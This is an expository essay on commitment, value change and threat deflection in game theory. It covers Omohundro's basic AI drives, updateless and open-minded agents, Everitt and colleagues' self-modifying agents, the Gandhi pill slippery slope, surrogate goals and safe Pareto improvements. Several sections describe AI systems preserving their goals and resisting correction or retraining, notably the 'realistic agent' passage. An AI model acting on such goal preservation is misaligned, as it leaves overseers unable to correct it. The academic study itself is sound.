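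In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gives a general argument of this kind. He expects advanced AI systems of any design to have certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them, including a tendency to protect their own utility functions. In a talk on the paper (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it used to care about. An agent that can foresee this has reason to prevent the change.

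Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent might have a strange utility function that rewards it for having a different one, or it might save storage space by deleting parts that it never expects to use. The relevant exception here, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict may be able to deter others by adding a term to its utility function that values retribution even at a cost to itself, and then revealing the change to them. A's bonus for retaliating is such a term. A's original values may recommend adding the bonus, but once A has it, the general argument applies again and A has reason to protect it.

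Agents with modified values don't resist every further change. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, suggests that a very poor system might let a marketer pay it to promote his products, and that a defeated military system would accept new goals that kept some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. A with a penalty of 5 would take back its old values if paid more than 1 per attack. A friend who still cared about A's original payoffs could think this a good deal. Without such an offer, any further change may lead away from the original values. Macintosh returns to the man who came to hate marbles so that his neighbour would give him five. If the man later met someone who would stop forcing more marbles on him only if he came to want more, he should change again, but only because he now hates marbles.

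### Setting an expiry date

A could decide in advance that the penalty will end on a certain date. It would then get its original values back without having to want them. The drug in Parfit's example wore off in this way, and the robber was unable to wait for that to happen.

If B can wait, the penalty only delays the attack unless B's opportunity passes first, because B gets −5 by attacking before the end date and 6 by attacking afterwards. For instance, if B's gain from a successful attack shrinks by 1 each year, B will have nothing to gain by attacking after a penalty that lasts more than six years. A known end date doesn't weaken the threat before then, because the penalty has its full effect until the last day.

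A must also be unable to postpone the date the penalty ends. If B is waiting, an A with a penalty of 5 expects 10 if it extends the penalty and −1 if it doesn't, so it would give up as much as 11 for an extension. By its original values, an extension is worth only 6.

If A can't postpone the date, it may prepare for it in other ways. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) describes someone who most wants a demanding career but foresees that he will later have a strong desire for children. MacIntosh thinks this person should treat the future desire like a force of nature to work around, not as a reason that already counts. The desire would probably ruin a demanding career, so he should train for a less demanding one. An A with a penalty for yielding could treat its future willingness to yield in the same way. Before the penalty ends, it could install a machine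 that retaliates automatically, which would make the expiry date useless.

Ending the penalty on a condition may work better than ending it on a set date. If the penalty lapses once more than 60 percent of attackers are undeterrable, it ends when, judged by A's original values, always retaliating becomes worse than yielding. But someone has to measure that percentage, and deterrable attackers would gain by making it look higher than it is.

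### Revising a policy

An updateless A still has its original values, so nobody needs to restore them. It won't drop its policy when it learns that an attacker is undeterrable, but the policy can specify different actions if the world changes. For example, A might retaliate as long as deterrable attackers are common and yield after they have gone. It would then avoid the pointless fights that an A with a permanent penalty keeps having.

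This works only for changes that A thought of in advance. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, LessWrong, 2023) describes updateless decision theory as one that "in some senses, does not learn", because it always goes back to the same prior beliefs. The paper studies agents that have never conceived of some relevant possibility, like someone who discovers a crucial rule midway through a board game. Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that commitment races could push early AI systems into fixing their policies while still unaware of a great deal.

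A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. This can be disastrous, or impossible if the newly discovered rule forbids the planned move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had known of the possibility. It then follows whichever policy is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

In an example from Macé and colleagues, based on the game of Chicken, Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she drives on, −1 if he drives on and she swerves, and −10 if neither swerves. So she plans to drive on whatever he does, and expects him to predict this and swerve. But he drives on, and it now occurs to her that some drivers might be crazy and never swerve.

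Let p be the prior probability that she now thinks she should have given to meeting a crazy driver. The policy of always driving on was worth −10p and the policy of swerving if he doesn't was worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 0.1. For example, if she thinks she should have treated crazy and normal drivers as equally likely, driving on was worth −5 and she should swerve.

Open-minded Alice is still updateless. If she chose act by act, she would swerve at any p, because the other driver is already driving on and −1 is better than −10. But at p = 0.05 she drives on even now, and crashes if the other driver is crazy, because that policy was worth −0.5 in advance.

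Others can exploit Alice's willingness to revise. Suppose p is 0.5 and the driver is normal. He can foresee that if he drives on, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made him swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would make it exploitable in this way. Here that agent always drives on, which is worth −5 under the revised prior, compared with −1 for open-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable agent, because it does best by the beliefs it now thinks it should have started with.

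An open-minded agent may still have reason to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think that at least one of the following would have to be true:

- Being open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now.
- Others treat closed-minded agents differently, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

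In the attack game, an open-minded A that had never thought of undeterrable attackers might adopt a policy of always retaliating. If an attack made it think of them, and it decided that it should have expected them to make up more than 60 percent of attackers, it would switch to yielding. An A with a penalty of 5 would keep retaliating regardless of what it decided. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well as their beliefs.

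### Whether a change of values is a permanent sacrifice

An agent that can't or won't undo a change of values may seem to have permanently sacrificed something it cared about. The argument for this has three premises:

1. In some situations, the new values favour different acts from the old ones.
2. The agent will meet some of those situations.
3. When it does, nobody will act for the old values.

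Even if all three are true, the loss may be small. We can write the expected loss as

L = Σ P(s) [u*(s) − u_v(s)],

where the sum runs over all situations s. P(s) is the probability of meeting s after the change, u*(s) is the most the agent could get there by its original values, and u_v(s) is what it gets, also by its original values, when it acts on its modified ones.

With a penalty of 5 and one undeterrable attacker in ten, A loses only when it has to retaliate and gets 0 instead of 4, so L is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If A could deter attackers without ever having to retaliate, it would average 9.4. The loss reduces this to 9, still much better than the 4 it would get without the penalty.

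An updateless A that always retaliates also loses 0.4, so this loss comes from carrying out the threat, whichever route A takes. A change of values can cause further losses where the commitment doesn't require A to do anything that leaves it worse off. For example, an A with a bonus of 7 won't give up 5 to block an undeterrable attack, as an updateless A would, so it gets 0 instead of 5. If it has the chance to block every such attack, its expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

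The second premise matters more the longer the change lasts. Suppose A gains 6 from a change of values in one dangerous year, and in each later year has a 1 percent chance of losing 4 because of it. The expected loss is 0.04 a year, so it takes 150 years to cancel the gain. An institution that expects to last for many centuries can't ignore this loss, though a person probably can.

The third premise is false if A leaves some of its money to an ally who shares its original values. Omohundro expects AI systems to create proxies that promote their goals, though he thinks they would trust their own commitment to those goals more than a proxy's. But if the ally could restore A's original values after an attack, B would expect this and attack. So the ally can promote A's original values in other matters, but not in the choice between yielding and retaliating.

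A preference can also be satisfied after its owner has lost it, even if no one acts on it any longer. Macintosh points out that people buy life insurance so that their families will have money after they die, when they will no longer want anything. Similarly, if A's new desire for revenge keeps B away, A has the peace it originally wanted, even if it now prefers a fight.

But an agent may value caring about something as well as the thing itself. A devoted friend might want her friend to do well and also want to stay devoted. For her, giving up the preference is a loss in every situation. Macintosh accepts that an agent with a strong enough wish to keep its preferences can't gain by changing them.

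### Replacing a goal or adding one

The loss depends heavily on the kind of change the agent makes. Omohundro describes a robot that cares only about chess and resists a change that would make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Suppose this robot plays ten games of chess a day. If someone replaces its goal with checkers, it gives up chess entirely, a loss of ten games a day by its original values.

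If someone instead adds checkers as an equal goal, and each extra game of either kind is worth a little less than the last, the robot plays five games of each a day and so gives up five games of chess. If someone adds only a desire to spend a day punishing anyone who cheats it, and the robot spends one day in a hundred this way, it gives up a tenth of a game of chess a day on average, and less if the desire deters cheats.

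An added goal can still completely displace the original one. If each game is worth the same no matter how many the robot has already played, and a game of checkers is worth slightly more than a game of chess, the robot will play only checkers. The penalty for yielding doesn't have this effect, because it changes the value of only one outcome, which can occur only after an attack. The penalty does affect A's behaviour before an attack, since A will give up more to avoid being forced to yield.

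### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask which agents would alter their own utility functions if they could do so at any time. They compare three kinds of agent, judging each by its original utility function.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
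|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its current or its future policy | Wants to | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent | Damaging itself |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | Avoids harmful changes | Resisting correction |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. A hedonistic agent does this because it will then rate whatever happens as perfect. From then on, it only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the attack game, a hedonistic A could likewise come to value every outcome equally highly, and be delighted when B attacked.

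An ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing itself will affect how it acts, so it sees no difference between harmless and harmful changes. It may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent refuses to exploit the bug, because its future self would no longer try to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose acts that are optimal by its original utility function. This result makes Omohundro's argument precise and shows that it depends on the agent foreseeing how a change would affect its behaviour and judging the results by its current values. But if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, the agent will resist correction. It might also stop itself from learning better values.

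The theorem doesn't show that A should never give itself a desire for revenge, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. In the attack game, this would mean that B couldn't respond to a change in A's values. A penalty for yielding would then deter nobody, and could only make A fight when it would do better to yield. But if B can see the penalty, A's original values favour adopting it, so a realistic A should do so. Judging changes by the original values can therefore support either goal preservation or commitment, depending on whether others can see the change.

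### Gandhi and the pills

Even a realistic agent uses its original values only until it first changes them. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) shows how a series of such changes can go wrong. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But suppose someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again.

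The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, with 95 percent of his reluctance left. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has already taken five, and he doesn't mind going down to 90 percent. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 percent more murderous than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he kills everyone he sees.

Suppose, for example, that each Gandhi considers the harm from taking k more pills equivalent to losing k²/10 million dollars. One more pill then does $0.1 million of harm and pays $1 million, so by his values at the time, he always has reason to take another. The original Gandhi would choose to take five, which leaves him $2.5 million ahead. A hundred pills would earn him $100 million but do harm equivalent to a $1 billion loss by his original values.

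Gandhi slides this far because each pill resets the point from which he measures harm. If the pills only made him care less about the same harm, he would stop where he first intended to. By the original Gandhi's values, the sixth pill adds $1.1 million of harm. The Gandhi who has taken five pills would count only 95 percent of that harm, about $1.05 million, and still refuse the pill. So a series of small changes isn't always a slippery slope.

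Alexander suggests that Gandhi should swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more. The commitment has to restrain a later Gandhi who would rather draw the line at 90 percent. Taking the next five pills is worth $2.5 million to that Gandhi, so the possessions have to be worth more to him than that. If the original Gandhi can't bind himself, and expects each later Gandhi to think only about the next few pills, he should refuse the first one.

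A could slide in a similar way. Suppose it already has a penalty of 5 for yielding, and then meets attackers who can pay it to yield. Each pays about 1, which leaves A with 5 by its original values and 0 by its modified ones. Raising the penalty to 11 would deter these attackers and bring A 10, but suppose the treatment has drawbacks that reduce this by 8, to 2. A accepts the treatment because 2 is better than 0 by its modified values, but by its original values 2 is worse than both the 5 it was getting and the 4 it would have got if it had never changed.

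### Whether the original values consented

The usual reply to the sacrifice argument is that the agent chose the change by its original values. If A still expects to gain 5 overall after allowing for the expected loss of 0.4, refusing the change would be the greater sacrifice. MacIntosh goes further, holding that once it is rational to replace a value, the old one should no longer affect what the agent does. On this view, the agent should act on its old values until the change and on its new ones afterwards, so it never has to act on both at once. But this concerns what the agent should do after the change. While A is still deciding whether to change, it should count every loss it expects by its original values.

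Macintosh uses the same idea to answer the objection that a person with very different values would no longer be the same person. He imagines Christ facing an evil empire that will attack unless Christ acquires the values of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. If someone wiped Christ's brain and gave it Strangelove's psychology by force, the result would not be Christ. But Macintosh thinks Christ would survive if his own love of people were his reason for changing, much as a person survives changing her beliefs in response to evidence.

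The reply holds, but only for changes that the agent chose by its original values. The original Gandhi would have agreed to take five pills but not a hundred, and the original A would not have agreed to raise its penalty to 11 at a loss of 8. The reply also depends on how well A estimated the loss. If A overlooked a situation in which acting on its new values does great harm by its old ones, it may discover the mistake later and not want to correct it. An open-minded updateless A would want to correct it, though B might exploit that willingness.

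## Surrogate goals as a harmless target for threats

A penalty for yielding protects A by making attacks unprofitable, but A is worse off for having it whenever someone attacks anyway. A surrogate goal changes less. Others can still threaten A, and A still gives in as often as before. But if A refuses and the other side carries out its threat, the damage falls on something A didn't originally care about.

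The idea comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice gives herself a strong new desire that nobody create a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. This changes her utility function from U to U + V, where V represents how much she hates the sphere. She hopes that Bob will now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he makes the sphere but Alice stays alive.

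### A threat to burn money

Suppose A has 10 units of money and B demands 5. If A refuses, B carries out its threat, which costs B 2 and A 20. A gives in with probability only 0.7, perhaps because it sometimes thinks B is bluffing. Now suppose A adopts a surrogate goal of preventing B from burning 2 units of B's own money, and B threatens to do that instead. The table shows A's payoffs according to its original values.

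| What B threatens | A if it gives in | A if it refuses | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To harm A | 5 | −10 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| To burn 2 of its own money | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

A gives in as often as before only if its modified values count the burning as a loss of 20. Its expected payoff is then still 0.5 by those values but 6 higher by its original values, with the whole increase coming from the three times in ten when it refuses.

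The change counts as benign because B has no reason to resist it. B still gets 5 or loses 2, with the same probabilities as before. In the attack game, by contrast, A gained 6 by making itself retaliate, but B lost 6. With the surrogate goal, however, A still loses money to extortion, 3.5 on average each time. Baumann accepts this limitation and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

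### What makes a good surrogate goal

B will choose the new target only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by threatening to harm A. If the burning left B 3 worse off, B would expect 2.6 from that threat and would go on threatening to harm A. If it left B only 1 worse off, B would expect 3.2, which could attract new threats. Suppose it takes 3 worth of preparation to threaten A at all. If B expects 2.9 from a threat, it leaves A alone and A keeps its 10. If B expects 3.2, it makes the threat, and A's average falls to 6.5.

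Baumann therefore wants the change to be "threatener-neutral", neither helping nor hurting people who make threats. If a change hurts them, they might punish it to discourage others from doing the same. They would aim the punishment at Alice's original goals, because those are all she has while she is deciding whether to change. Acquiring a taste for punishing extortionists would hurt threateners, as would firmly committing never to give in. Baumann thinks such measures may still be useful, but suggests adopting a surrogate goal first so that any punishment for them falls on the surrogate.

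A surrogate is hard to keep neutral for long. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap to produce, or other industries might use up the platinum, and the cost may differ between threateners. Baumann suggests a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten as the original goal does, or a rule that picks a different surrogate for each set of circumstances.

A single act also shouldn't be able to damage both the surrogate goal and the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both that goal and her life by threatening to kill her. Even if the goals are unrelated, he might threaten both to raise the stakes. Baumann proposes letting the disvalue grow without limit as the sphere gets bigger, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead.

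The surrogate should also make no difference when nobody is making threats. If A hates B burning B's own money, A would also pay to prevent accidental burning. If B had a 1 percent chance of burning the money by accident each year, A would spend up to 0.2 a year on prevention, which is a waste by A's original values. Baumann's sphere avoids most of this problem because such spheres hardly ever occur. A neater solution is a dormant goal, under which the event is bad only when someone causes it in order to carry out a threat. The agent then has to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult.

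Surrogate goals become more complicated when many agents adopt them. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each picks a different surrogate. A threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to create her sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may prefer the death threat. But if everyone shared one surrogate, people would face threats that originally concerned only others. Baumann proposes a common scheme in which similar goals get similar surrogates and different goals get different ones. He doesn't know how agents would agree on it, and they might gain by departing from it, for instance by choosing a rarer surrogate that attracts fewer threats.

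Baumann also considers surrogate goals whose violation would be good by the original values. If B threatened to give 2 to A's favourite charity instead of burning it, and A originally valued the gift at 2, A's average would rise to 7.1. But A would have to hate the gift when B threatened it and welcome it at other times. Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle.

### Delegates with altered utility functions

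Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized the idea in 2022 in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, each principal sends a delegate to play a game on its behalf and, by default, tells it to play as well as it can. The principals trust their delegates' judgement but can't predict what the delegates will do, or even assign probabilities to it. However, each principal can rule out some of its delegate's options and give the delegate a utility function different from the principal's own. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if no principal can end up worse off than under the default ones.

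In the Demand Game, Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland chooses the row and Bobbesia the column, and Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
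| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country invades an unarmed one, so both delegates will raise an army whatever they expect the other to do. This leaves the four outcomes at the top left, including a war that gives each country −3.

Suppose both countries tell their delegates to leave the army at home, and to treat two unarmed demands as though they were worth −3 to each side. The delegates then face the same numbers as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country really gets 1. If Aliceland would have won the desert and got 2, it still does. So neither country can lose by the new instructions, however likely the war was. (If each delegate would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, which is the game's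 symmetric equilibrium, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1.)

The false −3 serves the same purpose as the 20 that A's modified values assign to burning B's money. If the delegates used the true payoffs, an unarmed demand would be better than refraining whatever the other side did. Both would therefore always demand, and each country would get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2.

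The argument needs two assumptions about the delegates:

- They never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
- Once all such options are gone, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each player's utilities.

The top assumption lets us delete the unarmed options from the original game, and the bottom one lets us match what remains to the new game. Oesterheld and Conitzer call both assumptions weak, but neither always holds. Deleting options becomes implausible if the delegates can make their own commitments or will meet repeatedly. Matching the games can fail because, as Schelling observed, people often coordinate using the names and context of their options, and Oesterheld and Conitzer set such context aside.

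Aliceland could still cheat by sending its army against an unarmed neighbour. Each country therefore makes its delegate's instructions depend on the other's, like the programs that read each other's code. The delegate follows the new rules if the other delegate has the same instructions, and otherwise makes an armed demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can use such conditional instructions to support every safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, as long as the default gives each principal at least what it could get against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

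Alice changes her values without asking Bob to change his, so her case is closer to what Oesterheld and Conitzer call a unilateral improvement. In their example, two players' robots each choose between two projects and share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always gains by stealing from the resource, so robot 2 guards it closely, which makes both robots less efficient. Player 1 could forbid its robot to steal, and robot 2 would then guard the resource less closely. But this would also change what each project is worth to player 1, which might change the project the robots settle on, at player 2's expense. So player 1 forbids stealing and also tells its robot to value the projects as if the stealing and guarding were still happening. The robots should then choose between the projects as before, and neither player loses.

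Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that player 1 should care about player 2's payoff, even though it could commit itself to whatever suits it best, because people often punish those who use commitments to impose unfair results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Standard theory predicts that the proposer will keep nearly everything, but in experiments people often split the money equally.

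### How common safe improvements are

The Demand Game has a safe improvement because its unarmed options mirror its armed ones. In other games, the principals have to search for a harmless copy of the dangerous part. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether the two assumptions yield any such improvement is NP-complete, even with two players, so probably no method is fast for every game. The search takes time at most roughly proportional to m^l, where m is the total number of options and l is the number left after the deletions, so it is manageable when l is small.

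Improvements are much easier to find if the principals can attach any outcome, or any lottery over outcomes, to the delegates' choices. The delegates then choose between tokens labelled "demand" and "refrain", and if both choose "demand", the countries toss a coin for the desert instead of fighting. A strict improvement exists whenever the delegates might reach an outcome that could be replaced by a lottery that is better for one side and no worse for the other. A computer can check this quickly, given the outcomes the delegates might reach. But the substitution must not spoil the other payoffs. In the game of Chicken, drivers win admiration for risking a crash, so they wouldn't win it if a coin toss replaced the crash.

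Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study how to tell whether one given game is a safe improvement on another. If we allow any assumptions about how play in different games corresponds, the problem is co-NP-complete, so again there is probably no method that is always fast. But for natural assumptions like the two above, chaining a few simple inference rules is enough, which gives an efficient algorithm.

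### What A and B don't know about each other

In the worked example, A knew that either threat would cost B exactly 2. It could therefore have made the surrogate the better target by making it cheaper by a tiny amount. In *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), Baumann asks what happens if only B knows what it would gain or lose by carrying out each threat. Call B's payoff θ_O for a threat against the original goal and θ_S for one against the surrogate. B chooses the surrogate if θ_S is greater than θ_O, so A's expected gain from having it is

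p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O),

where p is the probability that B carries out its threat and T is the harm this would do to A's original goal.

To be fairly sure that B will choose the surrogate, A has to make it easier to threaten on average. But B can extract more from A when the threat is easier to make. Using the Nash bargaining solution, Baumann finds that A loses α/2 for each unit by which θ_S exceeds θ_O, where α is the threat's credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. A's expected loss is therefore α/2 times the average of θ_S − θ_O, counting negative values as zero.

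In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and θ_S is higher by μ on average. The table also uses the harm of 20 and the probability of 0.3 from the worked example, and sets α to 1, which maximizes the loss.

| μ | Chance that B chooses the surrogate | A's gain | A's bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 4.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
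| 2 | 92% | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 98% | 5.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

A does best here with μ a little above 2, although B will sometimes still threaten A's original goal. The surrogate is worth having because the original threat is so harmful. If that threat did only 2 of harm, A would gain about 0.5 from a surrogate with μ = 1 and lose 0.6. Baumann concludes that A can't make the bargaining loss very small and still be confident that B will choose the surrogate.

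B may also be unsure how much A really cares about each goal. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019), Baumann represents A's vulnerability to a threat by a number x, and shows that a higher average x may not be enough to make B target the surrogate. Suppose B knows that x is 4 for the original goal, but thinks it is equally likely to be 1 or 9 for the surrogate, an average of 5. If B's utility is 1 − 1/x, one of the functions Baumann considers, threatening the original goal is worth 0.75 to B and threatening the surrogate only about 0.44, because B mainly wants to avoid threatening something that A hardly cares about. To make B prefer the surrogate, A would have to multiply both of its possible values of x by more than 2.2, which would weaken A's bargaining position considerably. If B liked gambles instead, it would already prefer the surrogate. Baumann isn't sure that real threateners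 are cautious enough for this to matter much.

### A goal that A never seems to pursue

B also has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that this conflicts with the requirement that the goal make no difference in ordinary life. People learn what someone values mainly by watching what she does. Alice avoids danger every day, so Bob has plenty of evidence that she wants to live, but she never does anything that would show him she cares about platinum spheres.

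Alice could campaign against platinum spheres to show that her surrogate goal is sincere, but this would use up resources. If A receives one threat every ten years and the surrogate goal spares it a loss of 6 each time, such displays are worthwhile only if they use up at most 0.6 a year. Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems could do without them, because their designers might make their goals transparent to everyone or a threatener could simulate them faithfully.

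If Bob doesn't believe her, he will threaten her life, as he would have anyway. Alice still has her original goal alongside the new one, so she responds as before and is no worse off. But she should announce the change before she makes it. Once she hates platinum spheres, she has a strong reason to keep this secret, because telling people could invite threats.

### Whether the surrogate needs protecting too

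Baumann reports an objection from Yudkowsky, who had considered surrogate goals as a safeguard against an AI that ends up maximizing disvalue. Yudkowsky thought the safeguard would fail because the modified agent would want to modify itself again. In the worked example, A expects only 0.5 by its modified values when B threatens to burn the money. A could raise this to 6.5 by adopting a second surrogate goal, and would then have the same reason to adopt a third. It might also want to drop the surrogate altogether so that nobody could threaten it.

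If A dropped the surrogate, its original goal would be exposed to threats again. A series of surrogates seems less dangerous, since the threats would still target something harmless. But each new surrogate would have to be slightly more attractive to B than the last, which would make A's bargaining position a little worse. Like Gandhi with his pills, A could go further than its original values would have approved.

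Baumann's answer is that the agent could commit itself to making no more changes, for example by coming to value its modified utility function for its own sake. He admits that it isn't clear how to do this, and that a ban on all further changes might block some that the agent would later have good reason to make. (An updateless agent could avoid the problem by treating threats against the surrogate as serious without changing its values at all.)

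### Whether everyone would behave as before

The objections so far mostly concern how to design the surrogate. Vojtěch Kovařík, who also works on game theory, questions the framing of the whole proposal. He argues that a surrogate goal works fully as intended only if the principals and their delegates otherwise act as they would have without it. But once conflict becomes less harmful, everyone has reason to bargain harder.

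In Kovařík's example, a merchant's caravan meets bandits. The merchant makes 9 if the bandits leave it alone. If they demand a share at gunpoint and the caravan gives in, the merchant and the bandits each end up with 3. If it resists, each gets −2, so it normally gives in. Now suppose the merchant commits his caravans to treat toy guns exactly like real ones, and most bandits switch to toy guns. Against a toy gun, the merchant makes 4 if the caravan gives in and 9 if it resists, so he wants to send caravans that always resist. If a fraction ε of bandits still carry real guns, resisting earns him 9 − 11ε on average and giving in earns him 4 − ε. Resisting is better as long as fewer than half of the bandits have real guns.

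Bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns, and if the merchant has already told his caravans to resist, people will get shot. The change could also happen without his planning it, because merchants with more stubborn caravans would make more money, and such caravans would become more common. Kovařík expects something similar if people and institutions repeatedly send AI systems to bargain for them.

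In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that the merchant should also commit to resisting only as often as he would have if toy guns didn't exist. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem but had no idea how anyone could make such a commitment. A world without toy guns might have had quite a different history, so it is hard to say how often the merchant's caravans would have resisted in it.

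Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about the requirement and that it isn't so unrealistic. He granted that it would be a problem if he planned to give an AI system a surrogate goal in twenty years and that plan changed how he trained it in the meantime. But two people could send lawyers to negotiate, and bind themselves by contract to pay the lawyers according to the altered payoffs. Even if the lawyers knew that their clients don't mind the harmless version of the conflict, they would lose money by being too stubborn, so they would ignore a client who begged them never to give in. Oesterheld conceded that a client might choose a more aggressive lawyer, though he doubted that it would be easy to tell which lawyers were aggressive.

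Kovařík also pointed out that the parties may disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. In the Demand Game, for example, the two countries could toss a fair coin for the desert or one weighted towards Aliceland. Oesterheld answered that in some games, which one they adopt matters much less than avoiding the conflict. Even if the coin always favoured Aliceland, Bobbesia would get 0 instead of −3.

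Kovařík's main objection is strongest when someone with the original values keeps making decisions after the change, as the merchant does when he picks his next caravan. When an agent changes its own values, no such person remains, as Oesterheld noted, so a threatener mainly has to worry about what the agent did to prepare for the change.

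## Safe improvements made by policy alone, and the reasons to adopt them

An agent can redirect threats to a harmless target without caring about that target, as long as it responds to the threats as if it cared. In the earlier example, B demands 5 of A's 10 units of money and threatens harm that would cost A 20 and B 2, and A gives in seven times in ten. Suppose A keeps its original values but adopts a policy of giving in just as often when B instead threatens to burn 2 units of B's own money. B does equally well with either threat. If B chooses the threat to burn money, A's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 6.5, the same as with a surrogate goal.

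DiGiovanni calls this a concession-equivalent policy in the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A surrogate threat is a threat to do something that would leave the threatener worse off but wouldn't damage the target's original goal. The target's policy is concession-equivalent if, whatever the demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one.

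In the definition, α is a cost ratio: A treats a surrogate threat that would cost B x like a real threat that would cost B αx. If α is 1, B has no reason to prefer the surrogate. If α is 1.01, a surrogate threat to burn 1.98 has the same effect on A as a real threat that would cost B 2, so B saves a little by switching. B might then raise its demands very slightly, but neither side has any other reason to bargain differently.

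A needs a higher ratio if B doubts that A will follow the policy. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is bluffing and would never give in to a surrogate threat. Threatening to burn 2 is then worth 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.41 to B, compared with 2.9 for the real threat. To compensate, A has to raise the ratio α to about 3, so that burning 0.67 counts as much as a real threat that costs B 2. If B's doubt is above about 17 percent, no ratio is high enough, because B would prefer the real threat even if the surrogate cost it nothing. Raising α to 3 could also attract new threats, because a threatener with no doubts would then expect 3.3 instead of 2.9. Baumann found the same trade-off for surrogate goals.

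The policy avoids some side effects of a surrogate goal. A makes no effort to prevent accidental burnings, and it has no new concern that it might want to protect with a second surrogate. But A has to hand over money when it would lose nothing by refusing. An A with a surrogate goal counts the burning as a loss of 20 and can decide in the ordinary way. An A with its original values gets 10 by refusing and 5 by giving in, so it has to work out how it would have answered a real threat and respond the same way. If B expects A to reconsider, B will go back to threatening to harm A.

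### Bargaining as before and settling afterwards

DiGiovanni and colleagues leave the bargaining itself alone and change only what happens when it fails. Players again submit programs that read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains a default, which is the program the player would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that assigns to each wasteful outcome one that is better for both. It works like this:

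1. It checks whether the other program is a renegotiation program too. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. It applies both players' rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same result, it plays its part in that result. If they don't, it does what its default would have done against the other default.

In the example of the two assistants arranging a meeting, each person gets 3 from a meeting in their own favourite slot, 1 from a meeting in either of the other slots, and 0 if they don't meet. By default, each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, so no meeting takes place. If both assistants' rules replace a clash with the third slot, each person gets 1, without either assistant asking for less than before.

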